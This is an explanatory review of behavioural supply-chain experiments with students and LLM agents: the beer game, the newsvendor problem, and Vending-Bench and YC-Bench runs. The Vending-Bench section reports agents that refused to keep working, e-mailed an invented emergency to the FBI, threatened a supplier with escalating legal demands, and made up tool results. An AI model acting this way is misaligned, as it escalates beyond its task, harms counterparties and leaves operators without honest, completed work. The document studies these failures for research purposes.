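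Croson and Donohue therefore removed the forecasting problem as well. They told 44 business students, in 11 teams, that each week's demand would be a whole number from 0 to 8, with every number equally likely, and left this written on the board throughout the game. The cheapest policy is then to fix a target for the inventory position and each week order what the customer just ordered. With this policy, orders would vary by the same amount at every stage.

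On average, players further from the customer placed more variable orders, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. The average variance of orders was 10.7 for retailers, 18.6 for wholesalers, 47.8 for distributors and 58.0 for manufacturers. In 82% of the links between neighbouring players, the one further from the customer had the more variable orders. Without the bullwhip effect, that figure should be about 50%.

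All 44 players knew the demand, yet they still gave less weight to beer on the way than to beer in stock. On average, they ordered 0.24 fewer cases for each extra case in stock, but only 0.03 fewer for each extra case on the way. Both reductions should have been one full case. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a *b* of roughly 0.13, which is lower than in Sterman's sample, but the two studies estimated their rules differently, so the difference may not mean much.

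In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue showed every player a chart of all four players' stocks. Of the 44 new players, 42 still undercounted their own supply line, and retailers and wholesalers ordered about as erratically as before. Higher up the chain, however, the variance of distributors' orders fell by about half and that of manufacturers' orders by more than a third. Croson and Donohue think these players could now see a shortage building up below them and prepare for the large order it would cause.

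Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) retested that finding about shared stock levels in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, as part of a project that repeated ten influential experiments on how people manage operations. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) describe the project's results as consistent across sites and in line with the originals.

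### A game with nothing to work out

*Order Stability in Supply Chains* (Croson, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) reports the most extreme version. Customers bought four cases every week. All the players passed a quiz about this before they began, and the number stayed on their screens during the game. The game started with no stock, no unfilled orders and four cases arriving at each player every week. If all four players had ordered four cases every week, the team would have paid nothing.

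Croson and colleagues excluded two of the ten teams because their results were so extreme. Among the remaining eight, the median team paid $9,151, the highest order from the factory averaged 215 cases, and one factory player ordered 500. The median *b* was 0.08, so the typical player barely took the supply line into account.

Some players explained afterwards that they knew four was the right number but didn't trust the others to stick to it. One retailer wrote that they tried to keep four cases in stock "just in case something happened along the line". A factory player complained that incoming orders "would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4".

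Croson and colleagues call this problem coordination risk. A player can't be sure what rule the others will follow, and so wants a buffer of stock. A player who starts with no stock can build a buffer only by ordering more than four. That order leaves the supplier with a backlog, so the supplier orders extra to catch up. If the supplier also ignores the beer already on the way, orders begin to rise and fall in waves.

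To test the idea, they ran three more versions of the game, with 40 players in each.

| Version | Median standard deviation of orders | Median *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Constant demand, known to all | 15.7 | 0.08 |
| The best ordering rule announced to everyone as well | 5.4 | 0.10 |
| Best rule announced, and computers play the other three roles by it | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| No rule announced, but 12 cases in stock at the start | 3.8 | 0.24 |

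The 1.7 should be compared with the median of 3.9 for retailers in the original version, because a person surrounded by well-behaved computers receives perfectly steady orders, and in the other versions only the retailer does. The improvement is real but smaller than it looks.

Announcing the best rule made orders much less volatile, which fits the idea that distrust was part of the problem. But distrust does not easily explain why 72% of players in the original version departed from an order of four before anything had changed in their orders, deliveries or stock. Players with three computer partners knew that the computers would order correctly, yet this still happened 69% of the time.

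So distrust may make people react more sharply once something has gone wrong, rather than start the waves itself. The median *a*, the share of a shortage that a player tries to fix in one week, was 0.47 in the original version and between 0.24 and 0.28 in the others. None of these differences is statistically significant, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Players undercounted outstanding orders in every version of the game. Even when players were explicitly told that the best rule was to add up their stock and their outstanding orders, the median player still ignored about nine-tenths of the outstanding orders. The differences in *b* between the versions are small enough to be chance. Worrying about teammates can't explain the undercounting, because it persisted when the teammates were predictable machines.

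Spare stock did lower costs, even though nobody ordered more wisely. Starting each player with 12 cases cut the median cost from $9,151 to $1,890, even though storing those cases for all 48 weeks would cost a team $1,152. With a buffer, one odd order no longer causes an immediate shortage, so fewer people panic. Croson and colleagues compare it to keeping a good distance from the car in front, which lets a driver ease off the accelerator instead of braking hard. The buffer might not pay for itself where storage costs more than shortages, as with fresh food.

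### Ordering once for an uncertain day

The beer game makes a player deal with delays and with other people. The newsvendor problem has neither, and its only difficulty is uncertain demand. A seller orders once, before knowing how much will sell, can't reorder, and loses money on whatever is left over.

The best order has a simple formula. Suppose a product costs 3 francs, sells for 12, and is worthless if it doesn't sell. One more unit brings in a profit of 9 francs if somebody buys it and a loss of 3 if nobody does. It is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 25%, since at that point the expected gain (0.25 × 9) equals the expected loss (0.75 × 3). The seller should therefore order enough to cover demand 75% of the time. That percentage is the critical ratio:

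critical ratio = (price − cost) / (price − salvage value)

Salvage value is what a leftover unit sells for. Here the ratio is (12 − 3) / (12 − 0), or 75%. If the product costs 9 francs instead, the ratio is 25%, and the seller should run out three times in four, because each leftover unit now loses three times as much as a sale earns. That feels wrong to most people.

In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) had business students at Duke University order these two products, which they called "wodgets". Demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, so the best orders were 225 for the cheap wodget and 75 for the expensive one. Each student placed 15 orders for each product and could use a program to calculate the possible profits and losses for any quantity.

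| Product | Best order | Average order | Loss of expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High profit (cost 3, price 12) | 225 | 177 | 5% |
| Low profit (cost 9, price 12) | 75 | 134 | 61% |

The average orders for both products lie between the best order and 150, the average demand. Researchers call this the pull to centre. The orders were off by similar amounts for the two products, 48 units and 59, but the mistake cost far more with the low-profit one, so a trader with thin margins has much less room for it.

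Many familiar explanations fail because they would shift orders in only one direction. People who dislike risk or hate waste would order too little of both products, while people who hate disappointing a customer would order too much of both. One could combine a dislike of risk with a dislike of running out and assume that a different one wins in each case, but that assumption is rather ad hoc.

Prospect theory at first seemed a better explanation. It holds that people avoid risks when they stand to gain and seek them when they stand to lose, which could lead them to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. Schweitzer and Cachon tested this by repeating the experiment with demand between 901 and 1,200 for some of the students. At that level even the worst possible result makes a small profit, so prospect theory predicts orders that are too low for both products.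 The students ordered 1,093 of the high-profit product, where 1,125 was best, and 1,022 of the low-profit one, where 975 was best. Their orders were still too close to average demand, even though they had studied this problem in class the year before.

Two explanations remain. One is anchoring, in which people start from average demand because it is the obvious number, then adjust towards the right answer but stop too soon. The other is that people dislike being wrong. Someone who correctly orders 75 looks foolish if demand turns out to be 200, and ordering nearer the middle reduces the typical gap between order and demand. Both explanations would produce the same pattern of orders, so these experiments can't distinguish between them.

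Chasing the last round's demand explains less of the error. In the original experiment, students left their order unchanged in 64% of rounds. When they did change it, they moved it towards the previous round's demand more than twice as often as away from it. But the average order changed little over the rounds, and chasing can't explain why the first orders were already too close to the middle.

Su proposed in 2008 that random error alone might pull average orders towards the centre of the range. When the best order is 225 and the range ends at 300, there is more room to err downwards than upwards, so random errors would lower the average. Kremer and colleagues tested this two years later and found that random error could not be the whole explanation.

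The effect has been replicated, but whether it lasts is less certain. Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, repeated the experiment for the same project that retested the beer game. The University of Texas at Dallas' project page, *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, lists the outcome as a full replication. Schweitzer and Cachon saw no learning over their 30 rounds, but newer work by Deck, described in Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, found that experience makes the effect much smaller.

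Schweitzer and Cachon suggested having managers supply the forecast and using a formula to turn it into an order. They also recognized that a manager who knows the formula could skew the forecast to get the order he already wanted.

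## Do AI agents make the same mistakes in those games?

Some do, depending heavily on the model. Orders from agents built on older models fluctuate up the supply chain much as students' orders do, while several of the newest models keep their orders steady. When an agent's orders do resemble a person's, the cause is often different from the mistake people make.

### Agents against students

Long and colleagues fill all four seats of the beer game with copies of one model and use the same customer demand that Sterman used. The human scores come from 12 Georgia Tech classes, more than 100 students in all, who played under the same conditions over three years.

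With no tuning, a chain run by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 33% less than the students' chains. A chain run by Qwen-3 4B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on a laptop, cost 77% less. Over 30 games, the GPT-5 mini chain's costs averaged 3,927 and the Qwen chain's averaged 1,585.

Older models did worse than the students, but how much worse is unclear. Long and colleagues write in one place that these models incurred roughly double the human cost, and in another that many incurred about ten times as much. Ten times is too high for at least two of the models, because the paper also reports costs of about 13,100 for GPT-4o mini, roughly twice the students' average, and about 22,400 for Llama 3.3 70B, three to four times the average.

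Beating students is also weak evidence of skill. Sterman's teams had ten times the costs that a simple ordering rule would have produced, so an agent can have costs a third lower than a class of students and still manage stock poorly.

### What lowers the cost

Choosing a better model made the largest difference. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

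Long and colleagues also tried a budget cap, which stops an agent from spending more than a fixed amount. The cap keeps an agent that has run out of stock from placing a huge order, which its supplier would mistake for real demand. In a separate test, they told every agent how much customers had bought that week.

| Model | Average cost without help | Change with budget cap | Change with this week's customer demand |
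|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | about 13,100 | −39% | −38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | −41% | −25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | −25% | −18% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | −3% | −7% |

The cap seems to help least with the model that already orders sensibly, but even that is uncertain because the paper gives Qwen-3 4B's saving as 3% in one place and 22% in another. Setting a cap also requires knowing roughly how much customers will buy. In one experiment, Long and colleagues set it at twice total customer demand, which a real shop learns only afterwards.

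The wording of the goal mattered mainly for weaker models. When Long and colleagues changed "minimize total costs" to "minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs", costs fell by 44% for GPT-4o mini and 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, but hardly changed for stronger models. The longer wording presumably helps because it makes clear that shortages and surpluses both add to costs, which stronger models can infer without it.

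Using a better model in only one of the four roles can raise the whole supply chain's cost. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared two models that answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, with two that reason first, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, and ran 32 games of 20 weeks with each line-up. Four R1 agents averaged a cost of 487, against 751 for four V3 agents, and GPT-5 averaged 567, against 642 for GPT-4.1. But when a reasoning model replaced only the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer, that stage's cost fell and the whole chain's cost rose.

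Jiang and colleagues call this self-interested behavior, but they gave each agent the goal of minimizing its own costs, so the agents were following instructions.

### More information, mixed results

Giving agents more information did not always help them. Long and colleagues tested this with a central agent that sees the whole supply chain and passes selected facts to the others, but places no orders. When it passed on five weeks of past demand and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's cost fell by 69%, enough to take it from twice the students' cost to about a third below it. The stronger models did worse with this longer report than with the current week's demand alone. Figures on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made orders swing more.

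Seeing stock figures can help people order more steadily, as it did for the distributors and manufacturers in Croson and Donohue's second experiment. The evidence for AI agents conflicts. When Jiang and colleagues showed every agent the stock and backlog at all four stages, the variance of orders fell for all four models. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison with 11 models that do not reason before answering, and found this reduction in only two.

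Part of the disagreement is about standards of evidence. Zhang and colleagues counted an effect only if chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time. By that standard, only one of the four results from Jiang and colleagues' main test would count, the one for DeepSeek-V3. That is also one of the models in which Zhang and colleagues did not find the effect.

Jiang and colleagues also gave the two groups different instructions. They told the agents with shared information to make "globally optimal decisions" and the others to decide from their own local state. The first group therefore had a different goal as well as more information, and either could explain the improvement.

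Joo and colleagues tested a warning instead of a stock report. In their version of the beer game, an importer replaces the distributor and receives goods through a port. An approaching typhoon has an even chance of closing the port for three days. In half of the set-ups, the agents get a warning a week before the storm is due.

A sensible response to the warning is small. Only the importer needs extra stock, and an order takes four days to arrive. The best simple rule that Joo and colleagues tried used the warning to cut a total cost of roughly 620 by about 8. The same warning raised costs by 62 (about 7%) in a chain run by Claude Opus 5.5 and by 169 (about 16%) in one run by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both chains did worse with it on all ten demand sequences tested. Costs also rose on average for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by 17 and 26, but chance could explain those increases.

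Most of the agents stocked up even at the retailer and the wholesaler, which the port does not supply directly. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's extra orders drained the importer just as the port stopped supplying it, and the importer's backlog tripled. Joo and colleagues didn't give people the same warning, so we don't know from this experiment whether people would have handled it better.

### Do agents count what is on the way?

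The main mistake people make in the beer game is to undercount the supply line. Long and colleagues believe their agents make the same mistake, but they didn't estimate how much of the supply line the agents count.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the mistake directly. Customer demand was random, as in Croson and Donohue's experiments. Orders still varied more towards the factory, with variance rising by 74% to 82% along chains run by a single model. In every line-up, agents cut their orders less for a case on the way than for a case in stock. But the paper reports only that this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't report how much weight agents gave to the supply line, so readers can't tell whether an agent counted 90% of it or 10%.

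Joo and colleagues report weights for newer models facing the same kind of demand. Each agent saw its supply line as a number every day and aimed to minimize the whole chain's cost. The ranges below cover the four positions in the chain, and the costs are for games with no warning and an open port.

| Who orders | Share of supply line counted | Cost above a simple ordering rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 4% |
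| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% at most | 77% |
| Sterman's rule with average human values | 34% | 116% |

Three of the four models took more of the supply line into account than Sterman's typical player did. Sonnet took less of it into account, and at the retailer and the factory it ordered slightly more when more goods were on the way.

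In games without the storm, orders from all four models, including Sonnet's, varied less than customer demand at every stage, so there was no bullwhip effect. With the human-like rule, the variance of factory orders was almost four times that of demand.

Sonnet's orders stay steady because it reacts weakly to shortages. If its stock is ten units short, it raises its daily order by less than one unit, while Sterman's average player would add 2.6. Ordering the same goods twice does little harm when each correction is that small, so steady orders are weak evidence that an agent counts its supply line properly. The drawback of reacting weakly is that Sonnet's chain holds a lot of stock, which is the main reason it costs 77% more than the simple rule.

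Joo and colleagues used newer models, but they also gave their agents a shared goal and a history with one line for every past day. Those changes may have done as much as the newer models to reduce the bullwhip effect.

### Buying in bursts

An agent can also seem to track its supply line and still send large swings up the chain. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) adapted a classroom factory game into a chain of four companies, each run by an agent. Demand was about 12 units a period, give or take three, and each game lasted 12 periods. She tested three small models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

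All three amplified demand. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of orders at the top of the chain was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. A typical run of orders from a retailer using Luna was 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0. Luna and DeepSeek ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions.

The agents in Amar's game ran their stock down and then reordered in a burst. This is batching, one of the rational causes of the bullwhip effect that Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang described. But Amar's game has no fixed charge per order, so the agents gained nothing by it. Their explanations typically mention both current stock and incoming shipments, which suggests that they hadn't overlooked goods already on the way.

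A customer that buys in bursts looks to its supplier much like one that forgets its earlier orders, but the two problems need different fixes. An agent that undercounts the goods it has ordered but not yet received needs to see or use a more accurate total, while one that batches its orders needs a reason to place smaller, more regular ones.

Amar also ran a textbook rule that forecasts demand and orders up to a target. In games without a disruption, it amplified demand about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the top of the chain, more than some of the agents did. So high amplification in this game doesn't by itself show poor judgement. The figures are also rough, because she used only three demand sequences, and repeating a game with the same sequence changed some results by a factor of up to 17.

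### The newsvendor problem

An agent's mistakes should be easier to interpret in the simpler newsvendor problem. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) gave Schweitzer and Cachon's "wodget" task to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Each model placed 15 orders per product and repeated the experiment ten times.

At first sight, the models behave like the students. They order too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one. A measure from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, shows where the resemblance ends:

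adjustment = (order − average demand) / (best order − average demand)

An agent that orders the best amount scores 1, and one that orders the average demand scores 0. The scores below use average orders and an average demand of 150.

| Who orders | High-profit order (best: 225) | Adjustment | Low-profit order (best: 75) | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 177 | 0.36 | 134 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 0.43 | 175 | −0.34 |
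| GPT-4o | 176 | 0.35 | 169 | −0.25 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | −0.03 | 158 | −0.11 |

For both products, the students moved their orders away from 150 in the right direction, but not far enough. For the low-profit product, all three models ordered more than 150 when they should have ordered less. The pull to centre can't explain this, because it would raise a low order only as far as 150. GPT-4 seems to order about 180 whatever the product costs. The small Llama model ordered more of the low-profit product than of the high-profit one, when it should have ordered less.

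At a cost of 9 francs and a price of 12, any order above about 150 loses money on average. The students' average order would still make a profit, but GPT-4's would lose about 85 francs a round, which is worse than ordering nothing.

Liu and colleagues report that the errors persisted even when the models had the formula for the best order quantity, and that the models adjusted their orders toward the previous round's demand more than people do. The researchers attribute this behavior to the models' architecture and suggest that GPT-4 overthinks. They tested three models that differ in size, design and training, which is too few to establish the cause.

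Not all models show the newsvendor bias. In a 20-round test of five models by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and a lightweight Gemini 2.5 model overcame it. But the same two models did poorly at preventing the bullwhip effect in the beer game, so being good at a single calculation doesn't guarantee good orders when deliveries take weeks.

### The same direction but a narrower spread

Zhang and colleagues tested their 11 models on nine of the ten experiments from the project that retested the beer game and the newsvendor problem. The models often showed effects in the same direction as people did. On the newsvendor task, nine of the 11 ordered too little of the high-profit product and too much of the low-profit one.

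This test is fairly easy to pass. An agent that ordered 150 every time, without looking at the prices, would reproduce both halves of the effect because 150 is below 225 and above 75. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may match a human result for the wrong reason.

The models did much worse at reproducing how widely people's answers vary. People's orders for the high-profit product covered a broad range, while even the strong models kept ordering the same few quantities. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch with people in both the newsvendor task and the beer game. When Zhang and colleagues prompted this model to reason step by step, its reasoning often justified repeating one quantity, whereas people would have kept adjusting.

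In Jiang and colleagues' beer game results, the median variance of orders was 23 for GPT-4.1, close to the 20 and 31 for the two groups of people in the replication project. The mean variance was 58 for GPT-4.1 but 8,434 and 1,148 for the two human groups. A few people placed enormous orders, and the agents placed none nearly as large in any ordinary run. A company that used such agents to predict its managers' behavior might be about right for the typical manager but miss those who cause disasters.

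Some of this difference comes from the experiment, because different people have different habits, while runs of one model differ only by chance. Zhang and colleagues could often bring the models closer to people by changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The spread is therefore a poor guide to whether a model "thinks" like a group of people. A spread narrower than people's can still be far too wide for a business that needs predictable orders.

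### Are these human biases?

Delays and a limited view of the chain can produce the order pattern without any human example. Jiang and colleagues also trained two kinds of agent by reinforcement learning, using only rewards from the game. These agents were not trained on any text, yet their orders swelled up the chain, and they gave too little weight to the supply line. The order pattern therefore doesn't prove the common explanation that models pick up these habits from the human writing they learn from.

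An agent's habits also depend on its instructions. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) told some beer-game agents to avoid risk, some to be neutral and others to seek it. The risk-averse agents accumulated stock and produced the largest swings, while the neutral ones kept orders fairly stable. People seem harder to steer. In an experiment by Croson and colleagues, announcing the best ordering rule did little to make players count their outstanding orders.

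The models may also have learned about the beer game in training, since it appears in many textbooks and its demand pattern is famous. If an agent recognized the game in Long and colleagues' experiment, its task would be much easier, because it could predict that demand doubles once and then stays constant. It might equally recall that players are expected to panic. Joo and colleagues leave the game's name out of their prompt to make recall less likely, but their chain still has four companies, 12 units of starting stock and demand between 0 and 8, and a model might recognize that setup too.

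A model can get a problem wrong even when the answer has been published. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with the same product (wodgets), currency (francs) and prices as the original experiment. The best answers have been in print since 2000, but GPT-4 still ordered 175 wodgets when the best order was 75.

Joo and colleagues suggest testing the cause more directly by showing each agent its inventory position as a single number. If its orders then improve, the agent was probably failing to add up its stock and its supply line. An agent that buys in bursts would probably keep doing so.

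## Why do agents break down in the middle of a run?

In the first Vending-Bench, an agent could end its business by making a mistake about an incoming delivery. Most of the collapses that Backlund and Petersson described in 2025 began with an order that was due later the same day.

The traces, which are complete records of what each agent wrote and did, show how a run could break down. When an agent placed an order, it got an e-mail with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the order had arrived and told its sub-agent to fill the machine. But the goods might not arrive until later in the day. If they hadn't come yet, the storeroom was empty and the sub-agent reported an error. The agent only had to check again that evening or wait for the e-mail announcing the delivery, but instead it came up with another explanation for the error and pursued that while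 the machine stood empty.

### From an empty storeroom to the FBI

The best-known case is the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which covered about 18 simulated days. After the restocking errors, the agent searched the web for emergency contacts, then e-mailed an "Executive Team" about a "critical system failure". It also assumed that ten days without a sale would end the run, but the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It still had $476 at the end, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

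The agent then announced that it was closing the business. The simulation has no such option, so the $2 fee kept coming out of its account. The agent believed the business was closed, so it mistook the fee for theft and reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI. Petersson explains in the Latent Space interview that no answer came because the simulator had no way for the FBI to respond.

Whenever an agent replies without using a tool, the simulator sends a standard reminder to carry on. Sonnet refused, saying at first that the business was now "solely a law enforcement matter" and later that the laws of physics ruled it out. The exchange went on for almost 700 messages, including the reminders, and Sonnet's last reply was blank.

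Much of the early part is fairly logical if one accepts that the business had closed. *World Model Science* (2026) reports the same pattern in other long tasks, where agents keep taking steps that make sense individually after their overall picture of the task has become wrong.

Another Sonnet agent, which also hadn't understood how to stock the machine, blamed its poor sales on the location and started looking into permits for a new one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's supplier had sent its order, but the agent checked its storeroom only once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It threatened the supplier with legal action every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 for an order worth $272.50.

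The worst run by o3-mini also began with the agent wrongly believing that goods had arrived. Later the agent stopped making tool calls in the required format and instead wrote in prose that it would use the tool for skipping to the next day. The simulator sent its reminder, and the agent wrote nearly the same sentence again. It made no working tool call for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. Since tool calls move the clock, the simulated business presumably stood still.

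Gemini 2.0 Flash broke down but later recovered. By message 245 it had declared the business a failure, and about 700 messages later it was begging for something to do and offering to search for cat videos. Then it began to write about itself in the third person, as a character in a story. The character reluctantly checked its inbox and noticed that an e-mail it had seen before was dated after the failed attempt to restock. The goods had arrived after all. The agent told its sub-agent to try again, filled the machine and made some sales.

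### People make the opposite mistake

Beer-game players also misjudge goods on the way, but by giving them too little weight. Suppose a shop has an empty storeroom and 60 cans due today, so its inventory position is 60. Sterman's average player counts those 60 cans as about 20, and so tends to order more while waiting. The vending agents' mistake was like counting all 60 cans but believing they were already in the storeroom.

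An agent that makes only this mistake will still order sensible quantities. It will try to load cans that aren't there, get an error and lose part of a day's sales. The human mistake repeats every week and is far more expensive, yet the agents ended up with the worse result.

Both people and agents have difficulty distinguishing goods they have ordered from goods they have in hand, so the comparison helps explain how the trouble starts, but not why an agent would then write to the FBI.

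People invent causes too. Sterman's players blamed their customers for swings that their own orders had produced. But a beer-game player only decides how much to order and has to do so every week, so even a completely wrong theory can't stop the player from ordering. A vending agent can e-mail anyone about anything, or stop working altogether, so a wrong theory can determine what it does for the rest of the run. Only one person played Backlund and Petersson's simulation. That person kept selling to the end, but one person is too little evidence to show that people would never break down in the same conditions.

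### Why didn't the agents recover?

Sinha and colleagues' calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but agents' errors seem to cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. For tasks that involve operating a computer, the figures were 5% and 58%. When a mistake caused no visible failure, agents caught it in only about one run in seven.

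Part of that jump may come from the tasks, because a hard task produces many wrong steps whether or not one leads to the next. The figures also can't account for a collapse that lasts hundreds of messages. If each step depended only on the one before it, a 58% chance of another wrong step would put the chance of ten more in a row at less than half a percent. Something must therefore make recovery less likely the longer an agent keeps making mistakes.

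Repetition is a plausible cause, but this is still a guess. In the Latent Space interview, a host points out that Sonnet kept trying to quit and kept seeing the charge. A language model continues the text in its context window, and a window full of refusals makes another refusal more likely. The same could be true of o3-mini, where every tool call written as prose gave the model another example to copy. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) defines a meltdown as the change from coherent but wrong behavior to looping, self-contradiction and made-up tool results. It proposes detecting meltdowns from how varied an agent's recent tool calls are, and leaves the cause to future work. That method would have had little data on o3-mini, which had stopped making tool calls.

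Agents often fail even when the information they need to correct an error is available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Among other remedies, the paper recommends having agents recheck their beliefs against the environment, which for Haiku would have meant looking in the storeroom again.

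Gemini's recovery suggests that a false belief can be easy to give up once the agent checks it. *World Model Science* similarly found that false beliefs were shallow and recoverable in embodied tasks, in which an agent moves around and handles objects. Perhaps this is because such an agent keeps encountering the actual state of its environment, whereas Sonnet could keep writing letters without ever checking its stock.

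### Did the agents run out of memory?

Memory problems are an obvious possible cause of the breakdowns, since the agents had a 30,000-token context window. The model might have struggled to pick out what mattered in a long text, or an important fact might have dropped out of the window.

Backlund and Petersson looked at the first possibility by comparing the day the context window filled up with the day sales stopped. If the growing text were the whole problem, agents should have broken down before the window was full.

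| Model | Window full (average day) | Sales stop (average day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

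Four models stopped making sales at least two weeks after their context windows had filled. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, so models whose windows filled later did not reliably keep selling for longer.

Nine averages are weak evidence, though, and this correlation depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, it would be about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, so they appear to come from a single run.

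A correlation of 0.81 wouldn't prove much either, because the two dates would tend to move together whatever caused the breakdown. Runs ended after a fixed number of messages, so a busy agent filled its window and finished its run in fewer simulated days. The averages also combine very different runs. Sonnet's average of 102 days, for example, includes a run in which it sold nothing. It would be more useful to compare the dates within each run and to record when the agent made its first serious mistake.

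An agent that had lost an important fact might also stop making sales weeks after its context window filled. In a separate experiment, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more memory. If forgetting were the main problem, a larger window should have helped. The agent used its note-taking tools about equally often at every size, so it wasn't making up for a small window by writing more down. But the experiment covered only one small model, with five runs per setting, and a stronger model might have made better use of the extra text.

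The 2025 paper concludes that the breakdowns were not directly related to the context window filling up. But Backlund himself later said in the Latent Space interview that almost the main lesson of the first version was that "very filled up context windows" crashed the models, at a time when AI companies weren't really training for long contexts. The data don't show which explanation is right, but a full window can't be the only cause, since Haiku stopped selling, on average, more than three weeks before its window was full.

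### Newer models make mistakes and keep trading

The models in those traces are long out of date, and the leading models of 2026 don't collapse this way. They get through the whole year of Vending-Bench 2, even when deliveries are late, perhaps partly because it has better tools for notes and reminders.

Agents still make mistakes, but what they do after a mistake seems to have changed more since 2025. According to Andon Labs, the models it tested in September 2026 still "misremember prices all the time", yet they made thousands of dollars. Claude Fable 5.2 even invented causes for events, much as the 2025 agents did. 新智元 reports that it took a supplier's closure for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It was partly right about the suppliers. Its suspicions may have made it too cautious, but it kept buying and selling,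 and still finished twelfth.

### Going bankrupt with good notes

YC-Bench shows that agents built on recent models can still ruin a simulated startup without a meltdown. He et al. tested 12 models from early 2026, three times each.

The agent starts with $200,000, eight employees it can't dismiss and a market of contracts from six clients. Missing a deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. Completing a contract earns the fee but also raises the pay of everyone who worked on it, so the wage bill only goes up. Each completed contract also builds trust with that client, which can eventually halve the work on later contracts, but slightly lowers trust with the others. Some clients are dishonest and at least triple the work after the agent accepts a contract. The best plan is therefore to find one or two honest clients early and stay with them.

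Of the 36 runs, 22 lasted the full year and 14 ended in bankruptcy. Four models never went bankrupt, two did once, and six did twice. The results below are for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt | Notes written per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 |
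| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |

In He et al.'s simulation, dishonest clients were the most common cause of missed deadlines, and half of the models accepted these clients' contracts more often than an agent choosing at random would have. Agents missed many other deadlines because they assigned too few employees or the wrong ones to a contract, even though they had all the numbers they needed to foresee the problem. He et al. also attribute 47% of bankruptcies to dishonest clients, which can't be right as stated, because 47% of the 14 bankruptcies is about six and a half. The figure may refer to missed deadlines, which the paper does break down by cause.

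A longer memory helped some agents, up to a point. He et al. gave four models the last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns of the conversation. Three did best with 30, and all four got worse beyond their best setting. GPT-5.4 mini ended with 123% more money at 30 turns than at 20, but it had gone bankrupt in two of its three runs at 20, so avoiding bankruptcy in just one more run could account for much of the gain.

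With such a short window, written notes should matter a great deal. He and colleagues call them the strongest predictor of success, but they give no statistic. Ranking the 12 models by notes per 100 turns and by final funds gives a correlation of about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Stronger models may simply be better at both taking notes and making money. Gemini 3 Flash wrote almost no notes and repeated the same four commands every turn. It took on 12 dishonest contracts in a run and failed all of them, but completed enough others to cover the losses.

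Notes helped when the agent acted on them. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and had flagged the dishonest clients by around turn 25. But in August of one run, it accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist.

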